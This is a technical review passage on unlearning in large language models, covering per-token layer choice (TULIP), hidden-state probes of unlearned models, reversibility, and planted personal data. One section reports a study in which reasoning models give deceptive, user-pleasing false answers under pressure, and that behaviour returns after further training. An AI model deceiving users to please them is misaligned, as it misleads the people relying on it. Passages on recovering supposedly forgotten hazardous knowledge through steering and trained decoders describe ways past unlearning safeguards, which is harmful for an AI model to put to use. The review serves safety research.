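With α = 0.5, this subtracts a vector half as long as the hidden state. This change is large, but random vectors of the same length recovered much less.

The procedure restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and worked best in the middle and later layers. Directions from English questions also recovered answers in the other languages, as did directions from Chinese questions. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose α and the number of layers using the forget set. The direction could largely represent refusal, since DPO had trained the models to say that they didn't know. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure also worked on Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train refusals.

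These results strengthen the case for MUTE's approach, because they suggest that ordinary unlearning leaves the shared middle layers nearly unchanged. They also show that MUTE should be tested by trying to recover the chemistry answers through steering, or by asking in one language for a reply in another, neither of which Li and colleagues did. As with the original RMU, knowledge stored in the untrained layers might still be accessible.

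Unlearning across languages is the most direct practical use so far of the idea that layers specialize. Before unlearning anything, researchers can measure how similar languages are at each layer and use this to predict that both forgetting and retention will carry over to languages missing from the training data. But the pilot compared only two extreme layers, and the later RMU experiments on Llama skipped everything between layers 16 and 30, so the region's upper limit, layer 23, is untested. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Hindi was the only held-out language in the Llama experiments not written in Latin script. A proper test of the prediction would require running the same method at every layer, with settings tuned for each, and comparing the results with CKA and LRDS.

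## Choosing the unlearning layer separately for each input

The methods described so far use the same layer or layers for the whole forget set. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each token that the model should forget. It does this because, in an experiment, a model that had never learned certain facts could state them when given a single hidden state from a model that had learned them.

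### Giving the oracle one hidden state

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all of TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They also fine-tuned an oracle, a copy whose training data left out the 5% of authors to be forgotten. For each token in the answers about those authors, they gave both models the question and the answer up to that point. They then took the oracle's hidden state after layer l, at the last position, replaced it with the other model's state from the same layer, and ran the oracle's remaining layers.

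On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, because many tokens are easy to guess from the words before them, such as "is" after "The author's full name". With the patched state, it predicted 100%. Only that one vector came from the model that had learned the answers, so it must have contained the information the oracle lacked.

Ordinary activation patching can't show this, because in causal tracing the model that receives the state has already learned the fact, and its later layers could supply part of the answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that prediction has two stages. In formation, the model builds a hidden state that determines the token, and in readout, the remaining layers turn this state into output. The oracle can do the readout without having learned the facts, so they argue that unlearning should prevent formation and leave readout alone.

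The 100% is weaker evidence than it seems. After a patch at layer 32, the oracle contributes only its final normalization and output matrix, so its prediction will almost certainly match the other model's. The more informative result is how many layers before the end the patch starts to succeed. A successful patch also doesn't show which layers supplied the fact, as Nief, Reber and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025).

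### Where formation ends

For a context x whose correct next token is t, Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as

l*(x) = min { l : top token of Oracle_(k+1…L)(h_k(x)) is t for every k ≥ l }

Here h_k(x) is the state from the model that knows the answer, L is the number of layers, and Oracle_(k+1…L) stands for the oracle's layers after layer k. The patch has to produce the right token at the boundary and at every layer above it. If patches at layer 17 and at layers 20 to 32 do this but those at layers 18 and 19 don't, the boundary is layer 20.

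The researchers measured the boundary for the 39% of tokens that the oracle couldn't predict alone, and it varied widely between inputs. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024), which studied other models, gives an idea of how large such differences can be. It recorded the layer after which the logit lens's top token no longer changes. In one passage, GPT-2 XL predicts "artist" as the next word after both "wanted" and "the", settling on this prediction at layer 25 of 48 in the first case and at layer 40 in the second.

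The layer at which a word becomes the top prediction also depends on the kind of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report that in Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The first token of a multi-token factual answer did so at about layer 25, but later tokens of the same answer did so at earlier layers. In Pythia 6.9B, the tokens of a three-token answer emerged at about layers 27, 20 and 12. A name may therefore have no single best layer for unlearning, even within one answer.

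More recent models show a similar spread. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measures settling layers in six models, including gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. In five of them, the mean depth is below the median, which suggests that a minority of tokens settle much earlier than the rest.

The layers above the boundary do more than readout. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL tends to settle its second choice of token after its first, and its third after its second. If unlearning removes the first choice, the layers above the boundary help to determine what the model outputs instead, which is another reason to leave them intact.

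### One token through the procedure

No oracle is available outside experiments, so TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary. It picks the earliest layer from which the lens's top token stays correct through the last layer.

One TOFU question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. The answer is "The author's full name is Hina Ameen." The token after "is" is "Hina", assuming the name is a single token. If the lens gives "the" up to layer 21, "Hina" at layer 22, "Sara" at layer 23 and "Hina" from layer 24 onward, the estimated boundary is layer 24.

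The forget loss is the squared cosine similarity between the hidden state at this layer and the token's output vector:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of cos(φ(h(x)), w_t)²

where h(x) is the state at the estimated boundary, φ is the model's final normalization and w_t is the row for token t in the output matrix. Suppose the normalized state is (4, 3), the vector for "Hina" is (2, 0) and the vector for another name, "Anaya", is (0, 2). The lens then gives "Hina" a score of 8 and "Anaya" a score of 6. The cosine similarity with "Hina" is 0.8, so the loss is 0.64. If training moves the state to (0, 5), "Hina" scores 0, "Anaya" scores 10, and the loss is 0. Training gains nothing by pushing the score for "Hina" below zero, whereas gradient ascent can go on making an answer less likely without limit.

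For the token "Hina", the forget loss can change only layers 1 to 24. For another token with its boundary at layer 30, the loss would also change layers 25 to 30, which the model needs to read out "Hina". TULIP therefore adds a retain loss that keeps the hidden states of retain texts close to their original values at every layer. The researchers tuned only the weight of the forget loss.

The loss treats all tokens of an answer alike, including "name" and "is", which the oracle would predict too. Ideally, unlearning would not affect those tokens. The formula also gives no boundary for a token that the model gets wrong at the last layer. This hardly matters on TOFU, where the model has memorized the answers. But the model must often get tokens wrong in the research papers that serve as the forget set for hazardous biology, and there the method has to skip such tokens or use some other rule.

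### Comparing three lenses

Kim and colleagues compared the logit lens with two alternatives that require fitting, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, multiplies a hidden state by a matrix J_l before applying the final normalization and output matrix:

J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

The matrix J_l describes how a small change at layer l and position t would affect the last layer, at that position and later ones. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix.

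For each forget token, the researchers used the oracle to find the true boundary and split the hidden states into those before it and those at or after it. They then tested how well the correct token's score under each lens separated the two groups. The logit lens separated them best. The researchers suspect this is because the other lenses are fitted, which lets them predict the token before the model has finished forming it.

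Other work makes this plausible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites Gurnee and colleagues' argument that the tuned lens tends to skip a problem's unstated intermediate steps and show the final answer. The Jacobian lens shows what the model could express later, so *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading its output as a prediction of the next token. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens works best within a limited range of layers. Its fitting time is also a drawback, at 14.17 GPU hours compared with 0.06 for the tuned lens.

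A lens that separates the two groups well can still estimate the boundary poorly. For example, it could rank most states correctly while always placing the boundary four layers too high. The logit lens probably does place it too high, because it leaves out what the remaining layers would add to the prediction. The logit lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that, for GPT-Neo-2.7B, it had a bias of 4 to 5 bits towards certain tokens at most layers. Kim and colleagues tested TULIP only on Llama, Qwen and Zephyr models.

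### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for Llama-3.1-8B on three TOFU forget sets of different sizes. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. LUNAR, from *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), trains one MLP matrix so that questions from the forget set produce activations like those for questions the model declines to answer. Utility measures how much of the correct answers to other questions the model still reproduces.

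| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for whether the unlearned model and the oracle differ in the probability they assign to wrong answers relative to right ones. A value near 0 is strong evidence that they do. A value of 0.54 is no evidence of a difference, so LUNAR's average on the 5% set is less of a problem than its standard deviation of 0.41 over three runs. The test also becomes more sensitive with more questions. The sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, so some decline from left to right is expected.

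Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well it forgot in one run, then included that run in the average. TULIP scored 0.997 in that run on the 5% set, so its other two runs must have averaged about 0.84, which is still well ahead. Its lead was small or absent in some other experiments. On Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.42 on the 5% set, compared with 0.39 for RMU, and 0.16 on the 10% set, compared with 0.37 for LUNAR.

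PISTOL, a benchmark of invented business contracts, tests whether a model can forget one contract while remembering the same companies' other contracts. TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.75 to 0.80 on three models. The best competing method reached 0.25 on Llama-2-7B and 0.20 on Qwen2.5-7B, but GradDiff tied with TULIP on Qwen3-4B.

On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.8% to 58.5%. SimNPO lowered cybersecurity accuracy about as much, to 26.8%, but reduced MMLU accuracy to 56.3%. On biology questions, TULIP lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, the best result in the comparison, but MMLU accuracy fell by 6 points to 52.8%.

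RMU did worse, with 34.9% on cybersecurity and 45.2% on biology. But Kim and colleagues searched only layers 20 to 25 for its target layer on this benchmark, and Dang and colleagues had found that RMU fails in that range on Zephyr. When Dang and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7, biology accuracy fell to 28.8%, lower than with TULIP here. The experiments aren't fully comparable, since Kim and colleagues used retain texts from the same fields as the forget texts, which makes the two sets of texts harder to separate, but their search still left out the layers where RMU is known to work.

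When the models are asked about the author from Karachi, TULIP's answer is the closest to what unlearning is supposed to achieve. After TULIP, the model invents the name Anaya Jehangir, as the oracle does. After RMU it still answers "Hina Ameen", and after LUNAR it replies that the name is not provided.

The forgetting also carried over to rephrased questions, with a forget quality of 0.81. It persisted when each weight was stored in 8 bits (0.92) but was much weaker at 4 bits (0.30), where LUNAR scored 0.45 and RMU 0.35. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change along a single direction is too localized to survive coarse rounding. The differences between methods at 4 bits are within the variation between runs, and RMU's score rose from 0.14 to 0.50 after 8-bit rounding, so small differences in forget quality mean little.

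### Does the layer explain the success?

Kim and colleagues tested the choice of layer in three ways, all in single runs on the 5% set with Llama-3.1-8B. When they applied TULIP's loss at the same layer for every token, forget quality was highest near the second-to-last layer but stayed below that of the per-input version. Shifting every token's layer up or down from its estimated boundary by the same number of layers also lowered forget quality. In the third test, they applied other methods' objectives at the estimated boundary.

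| Objective | Utility: original | Utility: per-input layer | Forget quality: original | Forget quality: per-input layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

The first three objectives gained a lot of utility, nearly matching the oracle's 0.943. This could be because the forget loss no longer trains the top layers for most tokens, whether or not each token gets the right layer. Shuffling the estimated layers among the tokens would test whether matching layers to tokens matters. RMU might also have scored higher with a different fixed layer, because the search for its layer on TOFU covered only layers 5 to 14.

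The shift experiment comes closer to testing whether the exact layer matters, but only for TULIP's own loss. The estimate and the loss both depend on the answer token's output vector. Just below the estimated boundary, the lens ranks some other token first, so the hidden state is usually less aligned with the answer and the loss has less to remove. The experiment shows that the estimate suits the loss, as Kim and colleagues say, but not that the model finishes forming the answer at that layer.

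### A late layer for recently learned facts

The best fixed layer was almost at the top of the network, although studies of factual recall found that early and middle MLPs supply facts. The two results concern different token positions. In the three-step account of recall, those MLPs act at the subject's last token, and attention brings the answer to the text's last position only in the upper layers. TULIP measures and changes the state at that last position. A loss computed near the top can also change the weights of every layer below it, including the MLPs that store the fact.

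The loss is also better suited to late layers. If unlearning is always applied at layer 20, a token whose boundary is layer 28 may not yet be aligned with its output vector, so there may be little to remove. Fang and colleagues found that deeper layers were not generally better for KUDA, whose loss doesn't depend on output vectors.

The facts in TOFU are also unusual because the model learned them through recent fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They ran the original models but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while switching at all the other positions restored almost none.

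Sometimes either position alone was enough, so these models can retrieve a new fact at the last token even if nothing was added at the name. To find the layers responsible, the researchers used models that had learned the sentence pattern but not the facts in the direction tested. In Llama 3 and Gemma, switching only the MLPs and attention output matrices at the last token, in the last quarter of the layers, recovered most of the accuracy.

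If Llama-3.1-8B recalls TOFU's fictitious authors in the same way, the target layer would probably be late, but it might be earlier for facts from the model's original training. The model family could matter as much as the fine-tuning. Retrieval at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and much of the evidence that early and middle layers supply facts comes from GPT-2 XL.

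## What unlearning leaves in hidden states and weights

Most results for TULIP and its competitors are based on the text the unlearned models write or the probabilities they assign to certain answers. These results can't show whether the middle layers still carry a forgotten fact, or whether the weights that stored it have changed. Several recent studies have therefore examined the hidden states of unlearned models, and one planted personal data in known weights to test whether unlearning would change those weights.

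### Decoding the answers at every layer

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) give every layer of an unlearned model its own output matrix, which starts as a copy of the model's original output matrix. They train each matrix on 80% of the forget set, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and test whether it produces the right answers for the other 20%. Training adapts each matrix to its layer, so it can recover answers that the logit lens would miss. The method also tests whether whole answers can be generated, while earlier probes of unlearned models only selected from multiple-choice options.

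One question based on the BBC news articles in MUSE is about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, which was 2005. Llama-2-7B answers 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after unlearning with SimNPO. In both cases, the decoder three layers below the top still gives 2005.

The table summarizes the results. SAM is a version of NPO designed to make forgetting harder to undo.

| Forget set | Model | Unlearning methods | What the decoders found |
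|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 fictitious authors | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | more correct answers than the output, for almost all methods |
| MUSE, text of news articles | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | significant parts of the text, at several layers |
| MUSE, questions about the news | Llama-2-7B | the same five | more of the answers than the output, in the last layers |
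| WMDP, hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | substantial content, even where the output had almost none |

It makes sense that the decoders do better than the model's output on news questions in layers near the top, because attention brings a recalled fact to the last position only in the upper layers.

RMU's results depend on the type of test. On the multiple-choice version of WMDP biology, it reduced accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. It had also done well in earlier tests with linear probes. With the new decoders, RMU leaked considerably more than the other methods. A model can fail a multiple-choice question because its ranking of the four options has been disturbed, even if it retains the content of the answer.

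These experiments lack an important control, the same decoders trained on an oracle model that never saw the forget set. For Llama-2-7B, each decoder has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 dimensions) and learns from about 80 news questions. It can't memorize the test answers, but it can learn what answers in this set usually look like. In biology, a language model graded the answers with partial credit, so a decoder that had only learned to write plausible biology might score some points. On TOFU, several questions concern the same author, so the decoder could learn facts about that author from the training questions. An exact year like 2005 is hard to explain this way. For the average scores, though, only the difference from an oracle model would measure what unlearning left behind, and an oracle is easy to train on TOFU.

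### Information that the output matrix ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how a final hidden state could contain an answer without affecting the model's output. Suppose every token's output vector has the same second number, for example (3, 1) for "2005" and (2, 1) for "2004". A hidden state (a, b) then gives the two tokens scores of 3a + b and 2a + b. Changing b changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A model could therefore store the year in b, where a decoder with a different matrix could read it.

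They turn this into two bounds on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let S be the answer, μ_S the average position of the hidden states for that answer along some direction, and ε a measure of how unequally a step along this direction changes the token scores. The information that the output gives about the answer, beyond what the context already gives, is at most

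ε² · Var(μ_S)

and the information in the hidden state is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

where τ² is the variance of random noise along the direction and N(μ_S), the entropy power, measures how widely the positions spread. For normally distributed positions, N(μ_S) is their variance. If this is three times the noise variance, the hidden state contains at least ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit about the answer, even if ε is 0 and the output reveals nothing.

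The theorem assumes noise that is independent of the prompt, which doesn't fit a transformer, because the prompt fully determines its hidden state. Using mutual information to measure what a model knows is also a problem, because a hidden state that identifies the question is informative about the answer to anyone who has a list of questions and answers, even if the model never learned it. An oracle's hidden states would therefore pass this test too.

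The simpler point in the example needs no theorem, but it shows only that a model could hide an answer this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues believe that unlearning mostly works like this. The decoders that succeed in the last layers are compatible with their view. If a decoder succeeds in an earlier layer, later layers may instead have removed or overwritten the answer before it reached the output matrix.

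Their own method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), uses the decoders during unlearning:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain − β · (average decoder loss over the chosen layers)

The decoders learn to reproduce the forget set from the hidden states, while the model learns to prevent this. The experiments used four layers in the upper half of the 16-layer Llama model and four in the top quarter of the 32-layer one, but did not compare these with other depths.

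On TOFU, PARS reduced the share of answers that matched the correct ones in meaning from 26.7% to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for SimNPO, the next best method. The paper's introduction calls this perfect forgetting, which its own results contradict. It also claims that PARS reduced recovery on MUSE by 61% for memorized text and 19% for facts compared with SAM, but the tables show reductions of 35% and 10%. PARS still improves on SAM, which is evidence that acting on hidden states helps.

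PARS may also leave a different kind of trace. Min-K%++, a score used to detect training data, measures how far a model's probabilities for a text's least expected tokens are from their expected value, in standard deviations. The score for the forget set was −1.8 before unlearning, between −3 and −7 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but an oracle would hardly assign these texts such low probabilities just because they were new to it. A score so far below the others could reveal what the model was made to forget.

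### A trigger that stays readable

When the aim is to remove a behaviour, some of the information left in the model should be there. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studies two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ contains the fact that Concorde was assembled in Filton, for example, but when instructed to please the user, it agrees with a user who names another place. Unlearning should remove only the link between the pressure to please the user and the false answer, leaving the fact and the model's ability to follow instructions intact.

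Tang and Khanna's forget set contains only questions that the model answered honestly in a neutral context but deceptively under pressure. They train the model to give its honest answer under pressure, after stating in its reasoning that it has noticed the pressure and won't be swayed. They also train it on harmless instructions, such as a request to keep a secret. The rate of deceptive answers on new questions fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ.

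Probes of the hidden states after such training showed that the models still represented the context that had triggered the deception. The change appeared as an opposing shift in the late layers. A probe could still detect the pressure in the layers below this correction, just as it could detect a fact in the layers below an edit that overrides it.

A late correction plausibly explains why the forgetting was easy to undo. Further training brought deception back to near its original rate in QwQ and above it in the DeepSeek model. The same training made the original models deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept much of the behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original models had answered those questions honestly even under pressure.

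Removing every trace of the trigger would be a mistake here. When Tang and Khanna used honest answers that the model had written without seeing the pressure, deception fell just as much, but the models began to ignore their instructions more generally. They kept 2 of 30 secrets, compared with 27 and 28 before. For a behaviour like this, finding the trigger in the hidden states does not show whether unlearning has failed. That requires testing whether later layers still connect the trigger to the deceptive answer.

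### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether a limited amount of further training reverses it. They compare accuracy in the original model, after unlearning and after this further training:

Δ_u = accuracy(original) − accuracy(unlearned)

Δ_r = accuracy(original) − accuracy(after further training)

Forgetting is reversible if Δ_r on the forget set is close to 0, and irreversible if Δ_r stays large. Forgetting is catastrophic if unlearning also causes a large loss on the retain set. If accuracy on the forget set falls from 80% to 30% and then recovers to 78%, while accuracy on the retain set stays near 65%, the forgetting is reversible and non-catastrophic. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but non-catastrophic.

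Xu and colleagues tested six main unlearning methods on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems. The effects of a single request to forget were mostly mild and reversible. In Yi-6B, gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 54.0% on the retain set, so it was hardly selective. NPO reduced accuracy on the forget set by less than 3 points, which left little to reverse. With large learning rates and around 100 requests in a row, accuracy could fall close to zero on both sets and stay low. Xu and colleagues attribute such a collapse to structural damage rather than erasure. They report one case of forgetting that seemed both targeted and lasting.

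To find out what happens inside the models, they used four measures:

- PCA similarity is the cosine similarity between the directions in which hidden states vary most, before and after a change to the model. If this direction goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6.
- PCA shift is how far the average hidden state has moved along that direction.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which MUTE uses to compare languages, here compares how the original and the changed model arrange the same texts.
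- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of each weight. A low value means that small changes to the weight hardly affect the loss.

After gentle unlearning, the similarity between the model's hidden states and the originals (measured by CKA) stayed near 1, and later training restored it completely. After strong or repeated unlearning, it fell sharply in the deep layers and never fully recovered. Hidden states in multilingual models also diverged in the deep layers after unlearning. In both cases, some of the changed weights may be in earlier layers. Where the forgetting was reversible, even further training on unrelated text brought the hidden states back towards the originals. Unrelated text can't have retaught the forgotten material, so this is good evidence that the unlearning had suppressed knowledge rather than removed it.

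However, similarity to the original model is poor evidence that a particular fact survives. An oracle trained without a few hundred texts would probably also have hidden states much like the original's, with a CKA close to 1. Similarity measures can detect general damage, but they aren't specific enough to show whether a model still encodes one author's biography.

The definition of reversibility has a similar weakness when the further training uses the forget set. An oracle would also learn those texts if trained on them, so the definition would count its ignorance as reversible. In several of the experiments with repeated requests, accuracy on the forget set ended up higher than in the original model, so some of the "recovery" must have been new learning. A better test would be whether the unlearned model learns the texts faster than an oracle.

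Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of forgetting by how many layers change. In a network that only multiplies its input by w_1 and then by w_2, small changes e_1 and e_2 alter the product by

(w_2 + e_2)(w_1 + e_1) − w_2 w_1 = e_2 w_1 + w_2 e_1 + e_2 e_1

The last term exists only if both layers change, and adding layers creates many more such terms. If one of 32 layers multiplies its output by an extra 1.05, the result grows by 5%, but if all 32 do, it grows by 376%. The paper concludes that changes confined to a few layers are reversible, while changes spread over many layers can be permanent.

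Unlike a real transformer, their network has no residual stream. The experiments also varied the learning rate and the number of requests, but not the number of layers that could change. Larger changes may be harder to reverse simply because of their size. The results therefore don't justify spreading unlearning over many layers to make it permanent.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on directions instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mainly moved MLP activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and these changes were also the easiest to undo. Changes along directions with little variation were smaller but lasted better. Removing the dominant directions from the hidden states before computing the forget loss usually made the forgetting harder to reverse, although the improvement was small for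 some methods. The results suggest that two changes at the same layer can differ greatly in how long they last, but they don't indicate which depth to choose, because the researchers analysed all layers together.

### How small changes near the output can mislead

Scores based on tokens can also make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. If δ is a small change to the weights θ, the log probability of the answer y to the prompt x becomes approximately

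log p(y | x; θ + δ) ≈ log p(y | x; θ) + δ · ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

The effect of changing a weight depends on the gradient as well as on the size of the change. Xu and colleagues argue that the gradient can be so large for weights close to the output that a tiny change greatly affects accuracy.

For example, let the final hidden state be (4, 3), the output vector for "Paris" (2, 0) and the one for "Rome" (0, 2.6). Their scores are 8 and 7.8, so the model answers "Paris". If unlearning changes only the vector for "Rome", to (0, 2.7), the hidden states stay the same at every layer, but the score for "Rome" rises to 8.1 and the model answers "Rome". With only these two tokens, the probability of "Paris" falls only from 55% to 48%, but accuracy on this question falls from 100% to 0%.

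Most methods don't change the output matrix this selectively, but the example shows that we can't tell from a large drop in accuracy how deep the change goes. Researchers who compare target layers by accuracy alone may therefore prefer a layer where the answer is merely easy to disturb.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Even examining hidden states can't show whether unlearning has changed the weights that stored the forgotten data. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not identify the best layer for editing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined the corresponding question for unlearning. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), both studies showed that success at editing or unlearning doesn't causally depend on changing the parameters that localization methods select.

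This could mean that the location of stored data is unimportant, or that the methods find the wrong location. In an ordinary model, nobody can tell which is true, because finding the location requires another such method. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this circularity by deciding before training where the model would store the data.

The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and synthetic personal profiles, which included details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. Training on a profile could change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all weights. The models' general abilities stayed about the same.

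Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget set could be stored in only 15% of the eligible weights. The eligible weights excluded token vectors, normalization weights and the last two layers. When the researchers assigned each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize enough profiles.

To measure localization, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far unlearning had reversed the change from training on the profiles. The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. If two weights in the forget groups changed by 3 and 5, and three weights elsewhere changed by 1, 2 and 4, the forget-group weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the localization score is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that ignores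 location gets 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the one most favourable to each method.

AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits the MLPs in five neighbouring layers. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget and retain data differ. SimNPO can change any weight. OracleGrad is given the true location and applies a simple objective, gradient difference, only to the weights there. Unlike what is usually called an oracle model, it did train on the forget set. The table gives the results for email addresses. Reproduction is the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicts, and the MMLU columns give the change in points.

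| Method | Localization, 1B | Localization, 7B | Forget data reproduced, 1B | Forget data reproduced, 7B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

SimNPO, the most precise of the ordinary methods, is barely better than chance. OracleGrad's high score only confirms that it worked as designed. The more informative result is that its simple objective made both models forget the email addresses almost completely, while they still reproduced all of the retain data and lost little on MMLU. With SimNPO, the models also kept the retain data, but the larger one lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU, depending on the kind of personal data.

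Suppressing an answer does not require accurate localization. The 7-billion-parameter model reproduced as little of the forget data after MemFlex as after OracleGrad, even though MemFlex's localization score was exactly 0.5. This agrees with the studies of factual recall, in which an edit at one layer could override what other layers had written.

### Does better localization prevent recovery?

Boglioni and colleagues also tested how much of the forgotten data could be recovered. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles, SimNPO somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex many more. The researchers infer that precise unlearning erases data instead of hiding it.

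The results for other personal data weaken this conclusion. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, although SimNPO's localization was close to chance. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. Mostly the same profiles leaked after SimNPO and OracleGrad, so some profiles may be difficult to forget with any method, but few leaked after either.

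OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective as well as in being given the location of the planted data. Applying gradient difference to all weights, and then to a random 15% of them, would show how much of its success comes from the location. The planted data are also unusually easy to separate, because the forget and retain profiles were trained into different weights. In an ordinary model, the same weights may store both, in which case a method couldn't remove one without affecting the other, even if it were given the exact location. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places.

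The score itself can also underestimate a precise method. Suppose a method changes a fraction x of the planted weights and nothing else. Ties count as half, so its localization score is

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 0.5 + x / 2

The groups' weights are where the model could store the profiles, but it may have used some far more than others. If 1% of the planted weights contained most of the information, a method that changed exactly those would score only 0.505, less than SimNPO. By the same formula, OracleGrad's score of 0.915 would correspond to changing 83% of the weights it was allowed to change.

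LACUNA also can't test whether particular layers are the right place to unlearn. The planted weights are scattered at random over nearly all layers, so every eligible matrix contains about the same share of them. If AlphaEdit changed all the weights in its five layers equally, about 15% of the changed weights would belong to the forget groups, as in any other layer, and its score would be 0.5 even if those layers were the best place to intervene. Training could also have concentrated the profiles at some depth within the assigned weights, but the published scores can't show this because they aren't broken down by layer.

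The same training procedure could test layer specialization if each group's weights came from a few neighbouring layers. Researchers could then compare how well the model memorizes personal data, grammar or hazardous knowledge at each depth. They could also test whether targeting a layer below, at or above the planted data affects how much of it unlearning removes.
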